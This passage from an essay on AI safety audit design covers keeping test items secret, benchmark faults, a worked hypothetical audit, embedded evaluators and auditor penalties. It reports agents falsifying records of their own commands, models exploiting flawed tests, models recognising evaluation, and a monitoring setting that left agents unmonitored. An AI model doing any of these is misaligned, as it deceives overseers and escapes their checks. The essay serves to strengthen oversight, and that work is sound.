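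The developer doesn't need to read any test material to keep the power to stop a test, since it can cut off the auditor's access to the model. It could abuse this power to end a test that seemed to be going badly, so the audit report should list every stop and the reason for it. After a serious incident, the developer will need some transcripts to find out why its model behaved as it did. The auditor should then treat the test items in those transcripts as exposed and stop using them to certify that developer's models.

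### Faults that secrecy hides

Monitoring and draft reviews both raise the possibility that the test itself is wrong. When few people can see a test, a wrong answer key or an impossible task is more likely to go unnoticed. The error may even make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose an auditor considers a model dangerous if it completes at least half of a set of cyberattack tasks. A model that can complete 60% of the properly built tasks will score only 42% if 30% of all the tasks are impossible, so it will appear safe. The developer can't see the faulty tasks under an embargo, and would have little reason to complain about them if it could.

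Faults like these are common in AI benchmarks. Two benchmarks in the table, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, consist of programming tasks taken from real software projects and graded by automatic tests. The figures come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

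| Benchmark | What reviewers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | Serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks, of which software flagged 286 for closer review | 200 broken tasks (27.4%) according to AI agents supervised by a researcher, 249 (34.1%) according to software engineers |
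| FrontierMath | The full set of about 350 problems | Errors in 42%, leading to 135 corrections and 12 removals |

The figure for SWE-bench Verified doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a model often failed. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. The most common fault was a grading test that required details the task never mentioned. For instance, one test required a function with a particular name, so it rejected valid solutions that used another. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

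In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the grading tests were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass, so a high score does not prove that a test works.

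Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders find faults in them, but it doesn't ensure that anyone fixes those faults. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of all the benchmark's public tasks, which found that 15 to 24% were unsolvable. The author reported the problem to the maintainers and got no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

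Almost all of FrontierMath is unpublished. Epoch AI once had a random subsample of its problems reviewed a second time, and estimated that about 1 in 20 contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrected version in June addressed errors in 42%. If 42% of the problems had errors, even a subsample of 20 would contain one or none only about 0.03% of the time, so bad luck can't explain the difference. Either the earlier reviewers missed most of the errors, or the problems they checked were much better than the rest.

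Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions it commissioned. Many errors still survived until 2026, so showing a secret test to the developer is an unreliable way to find the test's faults.

### A neutral reviewer

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro used a method that a neutral reviewer could adopt. Software first checked each task's instructions, its grading tests and several models' attempts, and flagged possible problems. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks in the original software environment, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged it from the instructions, grading tests and reference solution before seeing the software's analysis, and referred disagreements for further review.

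A reviewer bound to secrecy could do all of this without involving the developer. OpenAI's agents ran on Codex, so a reviewer checking a test of OpenAI's own models would need an open-weight model instead.

The reviewer also has to choose which items to examine. Examining only those the audited model failed would create the same bias as letting the developer pick which grades to challenge. It would be better to run several other models first, then examine the items they all fail, those a weak model unexpectedly passes, and a random selection of the rest. Doing this before the audited model is tested also prevents the reviewer from favouring or harming a particular company.

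Some faults in a test appear only when a capable model finds them. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human would need. OpenAI's playbook reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. When people read the transcripts and excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The reviewer should therefore also read a selection of transcripts after testing, from both successes and failures, with the model's name removed.

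Before the audit closes, the developer needs to know only that a competent reviewer has checked the test. Afterwards, the reviewer can publish how many items it examined, how many it removed and how much removing them changed the score. It can also describe the kinds of fault it found and publish examples from retired items that are safe to release.

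## An embargo applied to an AI safety audit, step by step

Proficiency testing always tests the laboratory, but an AI audit may test the developer, the model, or an auditor's competence. How well the laboratory rules fit depends on which of these is being tested.

### Which laboratory rules transfer

The developer is like a laboratory's management, because it wants a good result and controls the working conditions. The model is more like the technician and the machine combined, since it produces the answers. The auditor is usually like the organiser, but it takes the laboratory's place if an outside body tests whether it finds a known fault in a model.

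| Laboratory rule | Developer | Model | Auditor being checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat samples like routine work | Use the same filters and settings as for customers | Works only if the model can't recognise the test | Use the usual team and methods |
| Don't run extra tests | No private trials on the auditor's items | Doesn't transfer, because answers vary by chance and the auditor may need several runs | Spend the usual time |
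| Don't discuss results before the reporting date | Don't seek items or results before the close | Copies under test must not exchange messages | Transfers unchanged |
| Don't send samples elsewhere | No other model or person may answer | No outside help that customers' version lacks | Transfers unchanged |
| Sign an attestation | Transfers unchanged | Doesn't transfer, because nobody can hold a model to its signature | Transfers unchanged |
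| Keep records | Keep the tested version too | Store logs where the model can't edit them | Transfers unchanged |

The Hugging Face incident shows why the model's column matters. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the investigators reviewed about 1.2 million message-board entries. Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own commands, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

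A laboratory keeps most of its staff and machines from month to month, so its score in March is some evidence about its work in April. But an AI audit result applies only to the version tested, because the developer can replace the model overnight. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds.

Models are also easy to copy, so the auditor can give each item to a fresh copy that has seen none of the others, and the developer can preserve the tested version in case of a dispute. But a developer that has the items can rehearse on thousands of copies. Keeping the items secret matters more in an AI audit than in laboratory testing, because a laboratory that runs extra tests eventually uses up its sample, while a developer can run the same prompt any number of times.

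### A hypothetical audit of an unreleased model

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer wants to release a model, and an auditor has to decide whether the model, with its safeguards on, helps with fewer than 1% of dangerous biology requests. The developer and auditor agree on this limit and the subjects covered. The auditor then writes the detailed grading rules alone.

That division of work isn't standard practice. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she works with the client to define a good result "a hundred percent of the time", because the field lacks clear standards. The client then knows how to satisfy the grading rules because it helped write them.

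**Freeze (day 1).** The developer freezes the weights, filters, instructions, tools and settings, and gives the whole package an identifier. It may keep developing other versions, but the audit result won't cover them. The contract lists the changes that would make the result lapse, such as new weights or a looser filter. From this point, the developer can still withdraw, but the auditor may announce the withdrawal.

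**Commit (day 2).** The auditor has written 2,050 requests, and a neutral reviewer has checked them. The auditor divides them at random into 1,000 for the test, 1,000 in reserve and 50 spares. It publishes hash commitments to the requests, the grading rules and the order in which it will use the spares, so that it can't later pick an easy replacement.

The model passes if it fails on at most 4 of the 1,000 requests. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass only about 3% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.5% meets the limit but would pass only about 44% of the time, so a larger test would be fairer to its developer.

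**Test (days 3 to 15).** The developer knows the test window but not the exact days. The auditor gives each request to a fresh copy of the model, and the technical protections keep the developer's staff from reading the prompts.

**The auditor records exceptions.** On day 7 the software crashes, and an engineer must open one transcript to find out why. The auditor logs the time, the engineer's name, the request and the reason, then replaces the request with the first spare. On day 11 the auditor finds that one attack also works on a product already on sale. It warns the developer's repair staff that day and logs the warning, but keeps testing the frozen version.

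**Close (day 28).** The auditor finishes grading, records 14 failures and locks the scores on day 22. The next day it sends the draft findings to three named people at the developer, who check them for factual errors. None of the three works on the model. The assessment closes when the auditor has dealt with the last correction and both sides have signed the log of exceptions.

The contract also needs a final date, say day 40. If the two sides still disagree then, the embargo ends and the auditor reports its current findings, with the disputes marked. Without this date, the developer could suppress a bad result by continuing to request corrections.

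**Release.** The table shows who may receive what.

| Information | Permitted recipients before the close | Release to others |
|---|---|---|
| The 1% limit, pass mark, subjects and test window | Everyone | At scoping |
| Test requests and detailed grading rules | Named auditor staff and the neutral reviewer | Failed requests go to repair staff after the close |
| Reserve requests | Two people at the auditor and the neutral reviewer | Only if a retest uses them |
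| Transcripts | Auditor, and the engineer named in a logged exception | Failed ones go to repair staff after the close |
| Urgent danger to the public | Named repair staff, immediately | In the public report, after the repair |
| Provisional result | Auditor and neutral reviewer, then the three factual checkers from day 23 | Nobody else before the close |
| Full report | The people who wrote or checked it | Executives and the board's safety committee on day 28 |
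| Public report and summary of exceptions | The same people | Day 38 |

The developer has ten days between the full report and the public one to repair weaknesses before attackers can read about them. This delay protects the public but doesn't make the audit result more reliable, so the developer shouldn't be able to extend it without a specific safety reason.

**Retest.** After the model fails, the developer repairs it and freezes a new version. The auditor tests that version on the 1,000 reserve requests and allows at most 3 failures. A model whose failure rate stayed at exactly 1% would have about a 4% chance of passing one of the two tests. If the retest used the original pass mark, that chance would be nearly 6%. The public report lists both attempts.

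A sequence like this still examines only one version of the model, late in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. A developer's internal use of a model can be dangerous long before release. The auditor could repeat the sequence on earlier versions, at dates it chooses, but some of the risk comes from the company's procedures, which testing a frozen model cannot measure.

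### How the design changes with the subject

The worked example tests safeguards, where the most valuable secret is often the method of attack. In a test of dangerous capabilities, where the developer benefits from a low score, the auditor should test a version without safeguards and collect the developer's advice on setup before day 1. The auditor should publish only a commitment to the score that would count as dangerous, because a developer that knew the score could aim just below it. The tasks should usually stay secret after the close, unlike the failed requests in the example.

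An auditor testing a model for behaviour such as deception or sabotage has to hide the test from the model as well as from the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20% later. The paper also warns that a model can show signs of scheming partway through training but not in the released version.

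The auditor should choose which saved versions to test only after the developer has committed to a complete list of them. The paper suggests that early pilots could let developers run the evaluators' tests on their own saved versions. This keeps costs low and protects the weights, but it reveals the tests to the developer, so the auditor should use only items it is willing to retire. The public report can also spoil a scenario if it describes the scenario in detail and a later model trains on that description.

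In an audit of **company practices**, the secret is which records and staff the auditor will sample. Depositing copies of the records beforehand protects that part of the sample, but employees' recollections can't be copied. At OpenAI, Apollo Research may speak freely only to employees the company has approved. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reprints an NPR story. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to others.

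It would be better for the developer to approve whole teams in advance and for the auditor to choose interviewees from them at random. Suppose 60 people work in the relevant teams and 6 of them know about an unreported incident. If the auditor interviews 12 people at random, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of them knows about the incident. If the developer picks the 12, it can leave out all six. An employee who knows something may still keep quiet, so random selection also needs whistleblower protection.

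### Two auditors testing one model

A developer may use several auditors at once, as OpenAI began to do in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing models during training to help debug them, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

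Goodfire's work is closer to a repair test than to a certifying audit. If Goodfire finds a behaviour and OpenAI fixes it while METR is still measuring it, METR's early and late results will come from different models. Two auditors who want comparable results should test the same frozen version and agree on an end date. They should also use separate sets of test items and share no findings until both have locked their scores, much as laboratories may not compare answers before the reporting date.

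Independent searches also help to estimate how many weaknesses both auditors missed. If auditor A finds *a* weaknesses, auditor B finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, a standard estimate of the total number is

N = (a × b)/m

Suppose A finds 12 weaknesses, B finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30, of which the auditors have found 18, leaving 12 undiscovered. Now suppose A had described its methods to B halfway through, and the overlap rose to 8. The estimated total would fall to 15, with only one left to find, although the model was the same.

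The formula assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, but both auditors tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is still a useful warning when the overlap is small, but the auditors lose it if they talk too early. An urgent danger justifies an exception, but the auditor who finds it can tell the developer without telling the other auditor.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

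In March 2026, during the first pilot of embedded evaluation, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that changing a single setting made the system misidentify an agent's traffic and leave it unmonitored. METR thought people who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure would be unlikely to find this flaw.

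Larger arrangements followed. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR researchers would get the same kind of access as Anthropic's employees. The table compares the terms reported in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) together with Mother Jones, and in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

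| Arrangement | Access | What the auditor may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers, with tools roughly like those of the company's risk assessment teams | Its own assessments. Anthropic can't block them but can ask for narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months. OpenAI chooses whom they may interview and can withhold some information | Reports, including the conditions and limits of its work |
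| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the team and decides on requests for more access | A report on released models only, after OpenAI has requested redactions |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce describes its access as not comparable to an employee's.

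Close contact between evaluators and the developer's staff makes an embargo harder to keep. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and people who share information expect to hear something back. An evaluator who has lunch with the monitoring team every day can reveal next week's test by asking an unusual question. The auditor could have colleagues outside the company choose the samples and hold the test items, and tell the embedded team only what it needs that day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* already recommends that staff outside the company review the findings, to keep evaluators from growing too close to the developer.

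Some of the security measures in the paper would also reveal the test. One is to label evaluators' traffic so that a mock attack doesn't cause a false alarm, but staff who see the label know that the attack is a test. Instead, a small group outside the monitoring team could hold the list of labels and step in only if the response threatened real work. The paper also mentions having lawyers review the evaluators' notes or a third party hold them in escrow. Escrow until the audit ends is better here, because the developer would learn what the evaluators suspect if its lawyers read the notes during the audit.

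The paper recommends continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter, because internal systems change quickly. Each quarter could then be a separate round with its own sample and close. The developer should be free to make repairs during the round, as Anthropic did when it fixed a gap in its monitoring within 24 hours of METR finding it. The evaluators should record each fault before it is repaired and count it in the quarterly report.

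Unannounced checks leave a developer no time to prepare, but according to the paper they are costly to arrange because visitors need vetting, devices and supervision. Embedded evaluators already have most of these, so they could do an unannounced check at little extra cost.

Information can also leak through commercial ties between an evaluator and a developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture's evaluators would have to keep test items and provisional results from both Anthropic and their own colleagues in that group.

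### Accrediting and testing the auditors

How well an embargo works depends on the competence of the auditor running it. Shea Brown, the head of an AI assurance firm, told Fathom that he would build accreditation first, because clients have "no way of telling externally" whether a company can do the work.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. An assessor could award an endorsement for secure testing after checking who can open the answer key, how the auditor logs exceptions, and whether it can replace exposed test items quickly.

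Proficiency testing could check whether an auditor finds faults. An organiser could prepare ten versions of one model and toss a coin for each to decide whether to plant a fault, such as a tendency to cheat on programming tasks. Auditors would all report which versions were faulty by the same deadline, without discussing them with each other. Firearms examiners have been given harder sets than others by accident, but auditors would not be, because model copies are identical. The organiser could also give each auditor the versions in a different order to discourage copying.

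If the pass mark is nine correct out of ten, an auditor that guesses passes about 1% of the time, one that judges 90% of versions correctly passes about 74% of the time, and one that judges 80% correctly passes about 38%. Ten versions are therefore enough to detect guessing but too few to rank competent auditors. The planted faults must also resemble real ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus, which was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment in it, so a similar model would be a difficult test case.

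Auditors may also lack the means to run a test they can design. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes, and found that evaluators who designed tests but didn't control the computing resources, funding or model access had at most partial independence. Separate endorsements for designing and running tests would make this limitation visible and let a small institute show its skill at design without owning expensive hardware.

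Accreditation shows what an auditor can do when an assessor is watching. To check its ordinary work, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Its inspectors could compare the published commitments with the dates of the first queries and ask people named in the exceptions log what they had received. It would also need to embargo its list of files to inspect, because an auditor that knew the list could improve just those files, as KPMG did.

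### Penalties for breaking the embargo

A contract is the quickest way to enforce an embargo, because it needs no new law or institution. After a breach, it can require the developer to pay for replacement test items, extend the testing, and let the auditor describe the breach in its report. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes already go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives, and finally to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But if the auditor leaks a test to a developer that wants a good result, neither party has much reason to enforce the contract. Accreditation should therefore require auditors to report every leak to the accreditor.

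Penalties for American clinical laboratories depend mainly on what information they got back and whether they used it. Penalties under an AI embargo could also take intent into account, so that engineers who break it without intending to cheat avoid the penalty for cheating.

| What happened | Effect on the audit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental leak, and nobody who could change the system or the records received it before the close | Replace items the auditor wants to reuse | None if reported promptly |
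| Accidental leak to someone who could use it | Discard the exposed part and test again | Corrective plan. The party at fault pays for the retest |
| Deliberate disclosure or request, with no sign that anyone used the information | Discard the exposed part and test again | Public notice, and suspension of the people responsible from audit work |
| Deliberate use to change the result | Withdraw the whole result | Loss of accreditation for an auditor that took part. A new audit by another firm, at the developer's expense |

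A reasonable suspicion should be enough to replace test items, because replacing them takes little effort and doesn't require accusing anyone. A penalty that ends someone's career in auditing needs a higher standard of proof, including evidence of what that person knew and did.

Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Keeping the embargo could be one of the conditions. An auditor that promptly reports its own mistake should keep the protection, since otherwise it would have a reason to hide the mistake.

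Fines alone are unlikely to deter a large developer, because the expected penalty has to exceed the benefit of cheating, as in Lazear's model. If an earlier launch is worth $50 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the fine would have to exceed $250 million, which few auditors could negotiate. Using frozen versions and fresh items to make leaks less useful is more realistic than relying on punishment.

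### Objections

**There are too few experts.** The example audit needs people to write the items, run the tests, review the questions and hold the reserve, and few organisations can do any of this. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in model usage. One investigator quoted by Mother Jones said the agents' output was often wrong or hard to understand. Long bans on changing jobs would make recruitment even harder. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among its protocols.

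An embargo restricts particular information for a limited time, so a specialist who has seen the items for one audit can work on another the next day, and one neutral reviewer can serve many auditors. A small auditor may still be unable to run the full design. If so, it should give up the reserve set before the frozen version or the exceptions log, because those two take few resources and let readers judge what the result means.

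The embargo itself adds little time to an audit, since a normal audit also needs time for testing, grading and a factual check. In the example, a pass takes 28 working days, and a competitor could release its model in that time. But much of the work, including writing and reviewing the items, can happen before the freeze, and tests of earlier versions can run alongside training. If the model fails, the repair and retest delay its release further.

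If a developer keeps changing its model until the day of release, no earlier test can cover the final version. The auditor could then test the model in the first days after release and post a notice that the audit is incomplete until it finishes. Customers would know the audit was unfinished, but they would be using a model that no independent party had cleared. For the most dangerous capabilities, delaying the release until the audit is complete seems less harmful.

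**Developers control access, so they can refuse strict terms.** This is the strongest objection, because they may simply choose a more accommodating auditor. Even sympathetic developers keep some control. UA.News reports that evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, although under SecureBio's own principles developers may not conceal unfavourable findings.

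An auditor can at least disclose a developer's refusals. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An auditor could do the same for each term of the embargo, and decline to call the result a certification if the developer could have seen the items. Brundage and colleagues suggest stronger outside pressure, such as requiring audits of companies that sell AI to governments. A buyer could require the audit to include an embargo, and a developer that refused would lose the sale.
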